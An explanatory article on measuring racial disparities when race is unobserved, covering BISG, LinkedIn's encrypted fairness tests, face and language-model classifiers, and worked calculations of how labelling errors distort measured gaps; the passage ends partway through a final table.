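Small groups can disappear when each person is assigned their most likely category. If each of 10,000 people has a 2% probability of belonging to the group "Other", about 200 of them should belong to it, but nobody gets that label because another category is always more likely. This probably explains much of a result cited in *STRATA* (2025), which presents a competing model. BISG labelled about 85% of Florida voters correctly but missed 99% of those in the "Other" category. Overall accuracy was still high because few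 voters belong to that category.

Totals are accurate only if the probabilities suit the population. Census tables describe all residents, and a bank's borrowers may differ from them. Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, found large BISG errors for Black Americans in small-business lending. The errors were related to socioeconomic status and distorted measured gaps in loan approval. A Black business owner who lives in a wealthy, mostly White area and has a surname that many White people share will get a low probability of being Black. If a lender has many such customers, their errors will not cancel out in the total.

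#### Tests against self-reports

The most direct test compares inferred race with what people say about themselves. Rieke, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Imperfect Inferences*, did this with Uber users who had agreed to share their demographic details for research. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez summarise the main result as showing that inferred race reliably indicated which group was worse off. Osoba and colleagues cite the same research as evidence that the quality of the inferences varies with age. One possible reason is that census tables usually combine all ages, although younger Americans are more racially diverse than older ones.

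Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez tested seven methods of inferring race on 267,212 loans from the Paycheck Protection Program, which supported small US businesses during the COVID-19 pandemic. The borrowers had reported their own race. Every method counted too many White business owners and too few Black ones. They also measured racial gaps in whether loans came from financial technology companies or other kinds of lenders. Some methods overstated these gaps, others understated them, and some reversed their direction.

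The two results are compatible, since each comes from one population and the methods differed. The loan data include only borrowers who chose to state their race, and they list business addresses, while BISG is meant for home addresses. But Greenwald and colleagues got similar results with both kinds of address, so the addresses are unlikely to explain the reversals. A company therefore can't assume that inference will get even the direction of a disparity right. It should first compare inferred and self-reported race on its own data, using the outcome it wants to study.

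Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez also found that no method was best for everything. They scored each one on labelling individuals, estimating the racial make-up of the borrowers and measuring racial gaps, and a method that did well on the first did not necessarily do well on the others. BIRDiE, a recent method built for measuring gaps, came close to the observed gaps between White, Black and Hispanic borrowers but was less accurate for gaps involving Asian borrowers. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez attribute this to differences between Asian borrowers from different countries, a kind of problem that can also cause errors in BISG.

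More than 170 papers cite NamePrism, which uses machine learning and proprietary data, but it came last on about half of the measures. Simpler methods that use only surnames, or names and addresses, usually beat it. NamePrism's creators designed it to classify nationalities around the world, which may explain why it does badly with US racial categories.

### LinkedIn's encrypted fairness tests

LinkedIn uses BISG in a system called Privacy-Preserving Probabilistic Race/Ethnicity Estimation (PPRE). The company wanted to test its AI systems for racial disparities without labelling any member or keeping a file of members' estimated races.

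PPRE counts each member partly towards every group, in proportion to the member's probability of belonging to it, rather than assigning the member to one group. The table shows this for three members and two groups, where the outcome is whether a recruiter contacted the member.

| Member | Probability Black | Probability White | Contacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.25 | Yes |
| B | 0.20 | 0.80 | No |
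| C | 0.05 | 0.95 | Yes |

The probabilities in the "Black" column sum to 1, and those for the contacted members sum to 0.75 + 0.05 = 0.80, so the estimated contact rate for Black members is 80%. For White members it is (0.25 + 0.95) ÷ 2 = 60%. These rates mean little with only three people, but LinkedIn applies the same calculation to large numbers of members.

Two teams carry out the test. The responsible AI team has the race probabilities, and the product team has the outcomes. The procedure prevents either team from seeing a member's identity, race probabilities and outcome together:

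1. The responsible AI team calculates BISG probabilities and combines them with answers from LinkedIn's voluntary survey. It first changes about 5% of the survey answers at random, so nobody can be sure that a particular answer is genuine. It also slightly lowers very high probabilities, which makes survey answers harder to tell apart from estimates.
2. Each team scrambles the member IDs with its own secret key. The order of scrambling doesn't affect the result, so an ID that both teams have scrambled looks the same in both files. The teams can match their records this way without reading each other's lists.
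3. The product team encrypts the outcomes before sharing them. The responsible AI team deletes the scrambled IDs after matching, which leaves it with race probabilities beside outcomes it can't read.
4. The type of encryption allows arithmetic on numbers that remain hidden. The responsible AI team multiplies each encrypted outcome by the race probabilities and adds up the results for each group.
5. The product team decrypts only the final figures for each group. Both teams delete the data on individual members, and the keys exist only for that session.

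Osoba and colleagues checked the arithmetic on artificial data with known answers, and the encrypted results matched those answers almost exactly. They then tested two LinkedIn ranking systems and found no statistically significant racial disparity in either.

That finding is weaker than it sounds. Under the test, a disparity counts only if the groups' confidence intervals don't all overlap, but two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the groups is statistically significant. The intervals also leave out the uncertainty in the BISG probabilities. Members whose name and address fit several groups count almost equally towards each, which makes the groups' results more similar. For one of the two systems, the team merged six racial groups into two, so it could not have detected a problem affecting only Hispanic members, for example, if the system treated the rest of their merged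 group well.

LinkedIn also compared PPRE with its survey. Using PPRE, it estimated that 23.3% of White members and 21.9% of Black members held senior jobs. An earlier analysis of survey respondents alone gave 34.6% and 33.4%. The gap between White and Black members was small in both cases, with White members slightly higher, but the respondents were much more likely to be senior, which is good evidence that they don't represent the membership as a whole.

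The encryption doesn't correct errors in BISG. PPRE uses surname and location figures from the 2010 census, so it misses 16 years of migration and population change. It also uses the racial categories of the 1997 federal standard, which count people of Middle Eastern or North African descent as White. The 2024 revision gives them a separate category, but LinkedIn can't use PPRE to test how its systems treat them until the surname and location tables include that category. A proposal to drop race from the US census could prevent new tables from being produced.

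The approach depends on a national census with standard racial categories. Osoba and colleagues doubt that it would transfer easily to the European Union, where the relevant groups differ between countries and might be defined by religion, migration or Roma descent. The encryption would work there, but the company would need another source of labels.

### Classifiers for faces

A photograph shows a person's appearance, which a name and address do not. FairFace's classifier was trained on labels from online workers, so it predicts how such workers would label a new face.

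Colombe, Krumer and colleagues (2025), in *Racial bias, colorism, and overcorrection*, used FairFace to study whether referees in the US women's professional basketball league call more fouls on players of another race. Perceived race suits this question because referees respond to the players they see. FairFace gives each face two sets of probabilities, one for four groups and one for seven. The researchers coded a person as Black if "Black" was the most likely group in either set. They also had human raters judge the photographs, so they could check whether their results depended on the software.

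FairFace can label the same picture differently depending on whether it uses its list of four groups or its list of seven. It labelled one referee White with a probability of 94% using the four-group list, and Latino or Hispanic with a probability of 62% using the seven-group list. The four-group list has no Latino category, so the classifier had to choose another group. Testers who use FairFace should therefore report which list the labels came from.

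These percentages also mean something different from BISG's. If BISG works properly, 75% means that three-quarters of people with that surname and address report being Black. FairFace's 94% is a score for how strongly the picture resembles faces that workers labelled White, not the probability that the referee identifies as White.

#### Combining names and photographs

Barnes, Ellis-Einhorn and colleagues (2026), in *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities*, needed race and gender labels for 5,670 computer science professors in the United States. They accepted a label inferred from the professor's name if the software's confidence score was high enough. For everyone else, they used student workers' judgements from photographs on university websites. This reduced the amount of expensive human labelling.

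They also surveyed the professors, and 820 replied. The combined labels matched the respondents' own answers 92% of the time for race and 98% for gender. These figures may be somewhat optimistic because the team used the same survey to set the software's confidence threshold, although it checked the race method on held-out answers. Because 84% of the respondents belonged to the field's majority racial groups, high overall agreement could also hide frequent errors for everyone else.

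Errors in name-based labels also tend to be more common for some groups. Barnes and colleagues found that the software got gender wrong more often for East Asian names, so they required higher confidence for those names. Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023) made a similar comparison in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, using a survey of authors in sociology, economics and communication journals. Designers who use such software should report its accuracy for each group as well as overall.

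### Language models that label social media users

Software that infers the demographics of social media users once had to learn from many labelled examples, which were scarce. In *Using Noisy Self-Reports to Predict Twitter User Demographics*, Wood-Doughty, Xu and colleagues (2021) describe the existing Twitter datasets as small, inaccurate or missing some of the four largest US racial and ethnic groups. General-purpose AI models can now do the task without being trained specifically for it.

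In *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to label 263 US users of X, formerly Twitter. They first gave the model only each user's names, then added more of the profile at each step. The table shows how often the model's labels matched those of human annotators.

| Information given to the model | Age (six groups) | Gender | Race | All three |
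|---|---|---|---|---|
| Username and display name | 35% | 94% | 69% | 23% |
| Plus profile description | 44% | 94% | 72% | 30% |
| Plus one post | 51% | 95% | 77% | 40% |
| Plus two more posts | 52% | 97% | 80% | 41% |
| Plus profile picture | 58% | 98% | 85% | 49% |

If a tester compared error rates by age, gender and race together, the model would have put about half of these users in the wrong group, even with the full profile. The researchers used an older model, GPT-4o, for the last step, so the improvement there can't be attributed to the picture alone.

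The human labels also make the task look easier than it is. The annotators judged race mainly from users' selfies and partly from what users had written about themselves. When the model also sees the profile picture, it uses much the same evidence, so the 85% for race mostly measures agreement about appearance. The team also replaced any user whose age, gender or race was unclear. Real users often have a cartoon as their picture or an uninformative name, and a model would do worse on them. Because the study left out people with gender-neutral profiles and allowed only "male" and "female" as labels, the 98% for gender doesn't measure how well the model does on non-binary users.

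Newer models would probably match the annotators more often, but someone would still have to ask the users their race to check whether the models identify it correctly. The moral objections to guessing real people's gender without their consent also remain, however accurate the model is.

### Labels for generated people

A person generated by an AI model has no identity to report, so a tester can measure how well viewers' labels agree but not whether they are correct.

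The prompt for a generated picture can't replace a self-report, because a request for "a Black woman" records what the user wanted. Comparing the prompt with how viewers see the picture is a good way to test whether the generator follows instructions, but it still measures appearance. Similarly, if a character in a generated story says that she is Black, her statement is part of the output being tested. CDT (2024), a report from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital rights group, treats disparities among real people and disparities in representations as separate measurement problems with different methods.

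In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label generated portraits. They gave three image generators 150 prompts, such as "A person from Baltimore", that each named an occupation, a place or a surname, and collected 100 pictures per prompt from each generator. They then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to label the person in each picture as White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino or Other, and compared the results with US census figures.

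To check Gemini's labels, two members of the team labelled 300 of the pictures themselves. Gemini agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other, with an average kappa of 0.715 compared with 0.786 between the two people. No classifier could match both people perfectly, because they sometimes disagreed.

Agreement was much lower for the Hispanic category (kappa = 0.463). The other label was White in 59% of these disagreements and Asian in 33%. Gemini tended to choose "Hispanic" for people whom the researchers saw as White, but the researchers also disagreed with each other. Such disagreement is understandable, since Hispanic people can have any skin colour or features.

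The audit's results are therefore more convincing for some groups than for others. All three generators produced a smaller share of Black people than the census figures, and confusion between Hispanic, White and Asian faces can't easily explain that. The finding that Google's Imagen 4 Fast produced too many Hispanic people for place names is much less certain, because Gemini tends to overuse the Hispanic label, which would have the same effect.

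Comparing the generated pictures with the census is also difficult because people report their own race in the census, while Gemini labels the race that a face suggests. Suppose 20% of a city's residents describe themselves as Hispanic, but viewers would recognise only half of them as Hispanic from photographs. A generator that represented the city perfectly would then appear to produce half as many Hispanic people as it should. The team could estimate this effect by having Gemini label photographs of people who had reported their race, and comparing the generated pictures with those labels instead of the raw census figures.

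Two researchers are also a narrow sample of viewers. If an audit is about what schoolchildren learn from generated pictures, it is best to check the classifier against a varied group of children or their parents, because the audit is meant to measure their perceptions.

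## Calculating how wrong labels change a measured gap

A classifier that labels 93.5% of people correctly can make a 20-point gap look like 12 points, 26 points or less than one point. The measured gap depends on both how many people are mislabeled and which people they are.

### Errors unrelated to the outcome

Suppose 1,000 of a bank's 10,000 loan applicants belong to a minority group. The bank approves 60% of minority applicants and 80% of majority applicants, a gap of 20 percentage points. A tester who doesn't know anyone's group uses a classifier that labels 80% of minority applicants "minority" (its sensitivity) and 95% of majority applicants "majority" (its specificity).

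| | Labelled "minority" | Labelled "majority" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority applicants | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Majority applicants | 450 | 8,550 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,250 | 8,750 | 10,000 |

The measured gap depends on what share of each labelled group is labelled correctly. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people labelled "minority" who belong to the minority, here 800 ÷ 1,250 = 64%. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of people labelled "majority" who belong to the majority, here 8,550 ÷ 8,750 = 97.7%.

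Let *a* be the approval rate for minority applicants and *b* the rate for majority applicants. Assume that, within each true group, the classifier's errors are unrelated to the bank's decisions. The 200 minority applicants it misses then have the same approval rate as the 800 it finds, and the 450 majority applicants it mislabels have the same rate as the other 8,550. The approval rate is therefore

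PPV × *a* + (1 − PPV) × *b*

for people labelled "minority", and

NPV × *b* + (1 − NPV) × *a*

for people labelled "majority". Subtracting the minority rate from the majority rate gives

measured gap = (PPV + NPV − 1) × (*b* − *a*).

In the example, the measured gap is (0.64 + 0.977 − 1) × 20 = 12.3 points. More than a third of the true gap disappears because each labelled group contains people from the other one. Under this assumption, errors can't exaggerate a gap, and they can reverse it only if people labelled "minority" are less likely to belong to the minority than people labelled "majority".

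Gaps for small groups shrink the most. If only 100 of the 10,000 applicants belonged to the minority, the same classifier would label 80 of them "minority", along with 495 majority applicants. PPV would fall to 14%, and the 20-point gap would look like 2.7 points. A tester therefore can't copy PPV and NPV from a study of another population, even if the classifier is the same. The formula also works for error rates if PPV and NPV are calculated for the same applicants as the error rate. To compare how often the bank rejects creditworthy applicants, for example, the tester needs PPV and NPV for creditworthy applicants alone.

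*ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) proves an equivalent result for race inferred from names and addresses. The proof assumes an ideal method that uses the correct probabilities and gives each person the more likely of two labels. If names are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same area, the labels always shrink the measured gap within that area. The result doesn't cover differences between areas, which can make the overall gap look larger than it is.

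### Errors related to the outcome

Suppose the classifier makes the same number of mistakes, and the bank still approves 60% of minority applicants and 80% of majority applicants overall. This time, the 200 minority applicants the classifier misses are relatively well off, and the bank approves 80% of them. The 450 majority applicants it mislabels are relatively poor, and the bank approves 55% of them. The measured gap is now about 26 points. If instead the missed minority applicants are poor and the mislabelled majority applicants are rich, the measured gap can almost vanish.

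| Approval rate, missed minority applicants | Approval rate, mislabelled majority applicants | Approval rate, labelled "minority" | Approval rate, labelled "majority" | Measured gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 67.2% | 79.5% | 12.3 |
| 80% | 55% | 55.0% | 81.3% | 26.3 |
| 30% | 95% | 77.4% | 78.1% | 0.7 |

The classifier's accuracy, PPV and NPV are the same in every row, so the tester can't use them to determine which row applies. Correcting the gap with the formula could also increase the error. It would turn the 26.3-point gap into one of about 43 points (26.3 ÷ 0.617), more than twice the true gap.

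Labelling errors are often correlated with outcomes because both depend on income and neighbourhood. BISG is more likely to mislabel Black applicants who live in wealthy, mostly White areas, and their incomes may also make them more likely to get a loan. The errors then move successful Black applicants into the group labelled White. Human observers can create the same pattern if they know the outcome, as when the cause of death influenced the race recorded on death certificates.

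### Which label counts as wrong

Whether a label is wrong depends on the concept the tester wants to measure. In the earlier hiring example, recruiters saw one in five self-identified Black applicants as White, so self-report is a noisy label for perceived race. PPV is 0.8 and NPV is 1, so the formula turns the 10-point gap by perceived race into the 8-point gap by self-report calculated there.

The 26-point gap at the bank could likewise be a correct measure of the gap by perceived group. Suppose the labels came from annotators who see applicants exactly as the bank's loan officers do. The bank approves 55% of the people the annotators label "minority", whichever group those people belong to, and about 80% of everyone else. Discrimination by appearance would produce this pattern. The gap by identity would still be 20 points.

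But differences in income would produce the same numbers. To tell the two explanations apart, the tester would need more information, such as a comparison of applicants with similar incomes.

### Single labels and probabilities

A tester who has race probabilities can turn them into single labels or count each person partly towards every group, as LinkedIn does. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) compared the two methods because earlier research had found that BISG exaggerated racial gaps in lending. The CFPB's use of BISG in car lending had led to a $98 million fine for one lender.

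A thresholded estimate labels only people whose probability of belonging to a group exceeds a cut-off, such as 80%, and leaves out everyone else. A weighted estimate includes everyone and uses the same calculation as LinkedIn.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. An advantaged group makes up 70% of the rich neighbourhood and 30% of the poor one, and the tester infers race from the neighbourhood alone. If a lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, the true gap in approval rates is 70% − 30% = 40 points. With a cut-off of 50%, the tester labels everyone in the rich neighbourhood "advantaged" and everyone in the poor one "disadvantaged", and so measures a gap of 100 points, while the weighted estimate gives the true gap of 40.

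The next row of the table is also from Chen and colleagues, with the weighted estimate added. The last row swaps the two groups' approval rates.

| Approval rates in the rich neighbourhood | Approval rates in the poor neighbourhood | True gap | Thresholded estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for both groups | 0% for both groups | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Advantaged 70%, disadvantaged 80% | Advantaged 20%, disadvantaged 30% | 10 | 46 | 18.4 |
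| Advantaged 80%, disadvantaged 70% | Advantaged 30%, disadvantaged 20% | 30 | 54 | 21.6 |

Thresholding mixes up race with everything else that differs between neighbourhoods. Weighting gives the wrong gap only when neighbours of different races have different outcomes. If the advantaged group does better than its neighbours, the weighted gap is too small, and if it does worse, the gap is too large. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) calls this a systematic underestimate, which is too strong, as the middle row shows.

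Chen and colleagues then used about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, in which applicants had reported their race. They inferred race from the census tract, a small area, because the public file has no names. Thresholding exaggerated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and higher cut-offs generally exaggerated them more. Higher cut-offs also left more applicants without a label, from 6.5% at a cut-off of 50% to 63% at 90%.

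Weighting understated the same gaps, because most people lived in tracts where lenders approved White applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge this kind of bias as a limitation. If White members do better than Black members with similar names and addresses, LinkedIn's tests will understate the difference.

Chen and colleagues warn against choosing a low cut-off just because it gave smaller errors in the mortgage data. The errors were smaller because two biases happened to offset each other, which might not happen in other datasets.

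Single labels also distort the size of each group. When Chasalow and colleagues labeled each Florida voter with the most likely race according to BISG, they overestimated the White share of the electorate by 5.8 points and underestimated the Black share by 2.2. Averaging the probabilities instead left both shares too low, but only by 1.4 and 0.8 points. *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (2024) finds that choosing everyone's labels jointly can remove this bias with almost no loss of accuracy for individuals. Joint labeling is useful when a company needs single labels, but correct totals don't guarantee a correct gap, because the remaining errors can depend on the outcome.

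### Bounds when labels and outcomes are in different files

A tester can also calculate every gap consistent with the data, without assuming anything about the errors. In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) consider two files, one with outcomes and one with race, that share details such as surname and postcode but cannot be linked person by person.

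Suppose a neighbourhood has 40 Black and 60 White applicants, and the bank approves 70 of the 100. At least 10 of the approved applicants must be Black, because only 60 applicants are White. At most, all 40 Black applicants were approved. The approval rate for White applicants could therefore be from 75 percentage points higher than the rate for Black applicants to 50 percentage points lower.

More informative details narrow the range. Suppose each applicant has one of two surnames. The first belongs to 45 people, of whom 38 are Black and 27 got loans. The second belongs to 55 people, of whom 2 are Black and 43 got loans. Applying the same reasoning to each surname shows that between 20 and 29 Black applicants were approved. The gap now lies between 33 points in favour of White applicants and 4 points in favour of Black applicants.

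Kallus and colleagues tried this on mortgage applications, using county and income as the shared details. The ranges contained the true gaps but were wide and included zero. A study of dosing for warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, gave clearer results because the shared details included genetic variants that help predict both race and the right dose. The ranges showed that a dosing algorithm was less likely to recommend a high dose to Asian patients who needed one than to other patients who needed one. They couldn't show whether it served White or Black patients better.

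Kallus and colleagues call any single estimate from such files "spurious", which is fair if the tester has no reason to prefer one value in the range. But a company can't do much with a range that runs from a large gap in one direction to a large gap in the other, so most testers will need to add an assumption and defend it.

### Using surnames to correct the estimate

BIRDiE, the method that came close to several observed gaps in the small-business loan data, assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people who have the same race, live in the same place and share any other recorded characteristics (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023, *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*). If this holds, differences in outcome between surnames reflect the difference between races.

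Suppose two surnames are equally common in a neighbourhood. Of the people with one of them, 75% are Black and the bank approves 65%. Of the people with the other, 20% are Black and the bank approves 76%. If *a* is the approval rate for Black applicants and *b* is the rate for White applicants,

0.75*a* + 0.25*b* = 0.65

0.20*a* + 0.80*b* = 0.76.

The only solution is *a* = 60% and *b* = 80%, a gap of 20 points. The weighted estimate of the gap for the same people is 6 points, because it assumes that Black and White people with the same surname have the same approval rate. BIRDiE applies this logic to many surnames and places at once, using a statistical model that keeps every estimated rate between 0% and 100%.

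McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on a million voters in North Carolina who had reported their race. Black voters were much more likely than White voters to register as Democrats, and every method underestimated this gap.

| Source of race | Gap in Democratic registration (points) |
|---|---|
| Self-report | 54.6 |
| BIRDiE | 48.5 |
| Most likely race according to BISG | 32.5 |
| Weighted BISG probabilities | 24.1 |

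The BISG labels were correct for nearly 80% of voters, yet the gap measured with them was 22 points too small. More precise addresses improved the results only slightly. Single labels understated this gap, although they had overstated the gaps in mortgage approvals. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) also reports evidence of bias in both directions, so a tester can't assume that a measured gap is a minimum.

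BIRDiE's assumption fails if a decision-maker discriminates by surname. It can also fail when surnames distinguish nationalities within a racial category, as with the Asian borrowers in the loan data. McCartan and colleagues suggest adding each surname's likely country of origin to the model and checking whether the estimate changes.

The choice between BIRDiE and weighting should depend on how the outcome is produced. A manager who reads written applications sees an applicant's name and address but usually not their race. If the race model includes everything the manager sees, weighting gives the right answer and BIRDiE may not. When race affects the outcome in many other ways, as it does with party registration, BIRDiE's assumption is more plausible.

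Both methods still need race probabilities. Chasalow and colleagues replace the census table of names with lists of typical names for each group, which a language model can generate. They tested the approach on Lebanese voters' religious sects as well as on race in the United States. The approach could help in European countries that have no such tables, though a tester would still need some self-reports to check the results.

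### Racial disparities in US tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) doesn't collect data on taxpayers' race. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) investigated whether the agency audits Black taxpayers more often, using about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits. They estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood, or whichever of these were available. They counted Hispanic and multiracial people as non-Black.

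They then calculated the gap using both the weighted estimate and the slope of a straight line fitted to the race probabilities and audit outcomes. The slope estimates how much more often the IRS audits people whose probability of being Black is 100% than people whose probability is 0%. In the example with two surnames, the slope gives the correct 20 points and weighting gives 6.

With perfectly calibrated probabilities, the true gap lies between the two estimates if both of these conditions hold:

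- Among taxpayers with the same estimated probability, the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others. This makes the weighted estimate too low.
- Among taxpayers of the same race, the IRS audits those with a higher estimated probability more often. This makes the slope too high.

Elzayn and colleagues had reasons to expect both. Names and addresses don't fully capture differences in household structure, which can affect audit risk. Some research also finds that Black Americans with more distinctively Black names have lower incomes, and audit rates are higher in some lower income ranges.

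To check these conditions, Elzayn and colleagues matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records that included self-reported race. Both conditions held. The check covers registered voters in one state, and only 47% of records had a unique match, so it is good but not conclusive evidence for the whole country. Comparing the probabilities with self-reports also showed that the method may underestimate how many claimants of a tax credit for low earners are Black, so the team tested several ways to recalibrate it.

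The audit rate for Black taxpayers was 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points higher than for everyone else, or 2.9 to 4.7 times as high. This is a large difference, since the IRS audited only 0.54% of all taxpayers. The assumption-free bounds of Kallus and colleagues were too wide to show which group the IRS audited more often.

The estimates were precise enough for researchers to look for a cause. Much of the gap was among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for workers on low and middle incomes. The IRS selected most of these audits automatically and didn't use race, but its main programme was designed to find people who had claimed too much credit. Simulations suggested that if the IRS had looked for the largest total underpayment instead, it would have audited Black claimants less often than others. More of the audits would have gone to people who hid business income, and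 each audit would have cost more.

Even after a good correction, the race probabilities are still estimates with their own errors, as *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (2024) points out. The paper proposes a "dual bootstrap", which carries this uncertainty into the confidence interval for the gap. A wider interval doesn't remove bias, so the tester still has to check the assumptions.

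### Rankings and advertisements

Wrong labels can do more damage when a system acts on them. For example, fair-ranking software may reorder a list of job candidates so that each group gets a certain share of the top places. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2025) describes an earlier study by Ghosh and colleagues that used inferred race in fair ranking. The rankings were unfair unless the inferences were highly accurate.

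Suppose a recruitment site reserves 25 of the top 100 places for minority candidates, using labels with the same PPV and NPV as in the bank example. If errors are unrelated to rank, only 16 of the 25 places go to minority candidates. About two more minority candidates appear among the other 75, for a total of 18. The site would still count 25 using its own labels, so it would appear to have met its target.

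According to Imana and colleagues, Ghazimatin and colleagues later identified how to estimate the true disparity in a ranking from inferred attributes. Others have studied how to build fair rankings from noisy labels. With a better measurement, the recruitment site would know that it had missed its target, but not which seven candidates were missing.

Imana and colleagues studied a related problem in advertising. An auditor pays a platform to show two job advertisements to the same audience at the same time, then compares who saw each one. This separates the effect of the platform's algorithm from other influences, such as who is online. The platform reports only totals, so the auditor can't use methods that need a probability for each person.

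Suppose 50% of the people who see one advertisement are Black, compared with 40% of those who see the other. If the auditor's labels have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, the auditor would label 42.5% of the first group and 35% of the second as Black. The measured difference would be 7.5 points instead of 10, which may be too small to detect.

Imana and colleagues correct for this by estimating the error rates on people whose race is known and adjusting the totals. They tested the correction on simulated advertisements to control the true amount of bias. It detected bias that an ordinary audit missed because the sample or the bias was small. Because the advertisements were simulated, the results depend on the error rates being similar for a real audience.

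### Checking a small self-reported sample

A tester can replace many of these assumptions with data by asking a random sample of people to state their group. In a test of perception, annotators who resemble the decision-makers would label the sample instead. The tester should sample separately from each combination of label and outcome. The table shows what a perfect check would find at the bank with the 26-point measured gap.

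| Label | Bank's decision | People | Share who belong to the minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | Approved | 688 | 64.0% |
| Minority | Rejected | 562 | 64.1% |
| Majority | Approved | 7,112 | 2.2% |
| Majority | Rejected | 1,638 | 2.4% |

Multiplying the number of people in each row by that row's minority share gives 440 + 160 = 600 approved minority applicants and 360 + 40 = 400 rejected ones, so the minority approval rate is 60%. The remaining 7,200 approvals went to the 9,000 majority applicants, a rate of 80%. The calculation recovers the true 20-point gap without assuming that errors are unrelated to the outcome.

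The simple formula does not apply to this table, even though PPV is 64% for both approved and rejected applicants. The formula requires the bank to approve correctly and incorrectly labelled members of the same group at the same rate. Here the bank approves 55% of the minority applicants the classifier labels correctly and 80% of those it misses. In the original example, where the formula does apply, PPV is 57% among approved applicants and 78% among rejected ones.

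The largest row needs the largest sample. If the tester asks 100 people from each row, only about two of the 100 who were labelled "majority" and approved will belong to the minority. By chance, the tester could easily find none or five, which would put the estimated approval rate for the minority at 52% or 67%, even if the results for the other rows were exactly right. With 2,000 people from that row, the range narrows to about 58% to 62%.

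Selective non-response can still distort the result, but sampling each row separately removes part of the problem. A higher reply rate among approved applicants than rejected ones doesn't bias the estimate, because the tester already knows how many people are in each row. Bias arises when groups within the same row reply at different rates. If minority applicants in the largest row were half as likely to reply as majority applicants, the tester would estimate that the row held only about half of its actual 160 minority applicants, and would put the gap at nearly 24 points.

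## Reporting results when a person has more than one label

Even when every label is accurate, a tester has to decide how to count people who have more than one. Someone may select both "Black" and "White" on a form, or describe herself as Hispanic while annotators label her White. The choice can change the gaps measured between groups for the same system.

### People who select several categories

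Suppose 1,000 people answer a question about race that lets them choose more than one category, and a tester counts a system's errors.

| Answer | People | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White only | 700 | 35 | 5% |
| Black only | 200 | 24 | 12% |
| White and Black | 100 | 8 | 8% |

In SPD 15, the Office of Management and Budget describes three ways to present such answers.

The "alone or in combination" approach counts people in every group they selected. The White group has 800 members and an error rate of 43 ÷ 800 = 5.4%, and the Black group has 300 members and an error rate of 32 ÷ 300 = 10.7%. This suits a tester who wants to include everyone who might face, for example, discrimination against Black people. The group sizes add up to 110% of the sample because 100 people count twice.

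The "most frequent multiple responses" approach treats each common combination as a separate group, which here gives the three rows of the table. It shows the error rates for people who chose only one category (5% and 12%) and whether the rate is different for people who chose both. A tester who publishes only the two "alone" figures leaves out the 100 people who chose both.

The third approach puts everyone who chose more than one category into a single multiracial group. In this example it gives the same three rows, because there is only one combination. But if another 100 people selected White and Asian, and the system made errors on two of them, the multiracial group's error rate would be 10 ÷ 200 = 5%. That matches the rate for people who are White only and hides the 8% rate for people who are White and Black. According to the directive, agencies should use this approach only alongside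 one of the others, because it may move over half of American Indians and Pacific Islanders out of their own groups.

A fourth comparison, which the directive doesn't list, works well when testing for discrimination against one group. The tester compares everyone who selected "Black" (10.7%) with everyone who didn't (5%). This counts each of the 1,000 people once.

An agency has to apply the same rule to every category in a table, whichever approach it chooses. When the directive came out in 2024, most US civil rights reports did not do this. They counted anyone who selected "Hispanic" as Hispanic and not in any other group, so Black Hispanic people were missing from the figures for Black people.

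#### Testing groups that overlap

The usual 95% confidence interval for the gap between two error rates is

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) ÷ *n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ÷ *n*₂).

This assumes that nobody belongs to both groups. In the "alone or in combination" figures, an error on someone who is both White and Black raises both groups' error rates, so chance errors among these people partly cancel out when the tester subtracts one rate from the other.

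To allow for this, the tester can write the gap in terms of the three groups that don't overlap. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the error rates for White only, Black only and both,

gap = (200*b* + 100*c*) ÷ 300 − (700*a* + 100*c*) ÷ 800 = 0.667*b* + 0.208*c* − 0.875*a*.

The variance of the gap is the sum of each group's variance, *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*, multiplied by the square of its weight. The gap is 5.3 points, give or take 3.5. The usual formula gives a margin of 3.8 points, which overstates the uncertainty and could lead a tester to miss a real gap. The overstatement grows as more people belong to both groups.

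A bootstrap gives the interval without the algebra. The tester repeatedly draws 1,000 people at random from the sample, with replacement, keeping each person's answers together, and recalculates the gap each time. The middle 95% of these gaps form the interval.

### People with labels from two sources

When a dataset has both self-reported and perceived labels, a cross-table can show patterns that are hidden when results are broken down by only one of them. The example below compares two systems tested on the same 10,000 people.

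| Self-reported | Perceived | People | Error rate, system A | Error rate, system B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | Hispanic | 1,600 | 15% | 12.5% |
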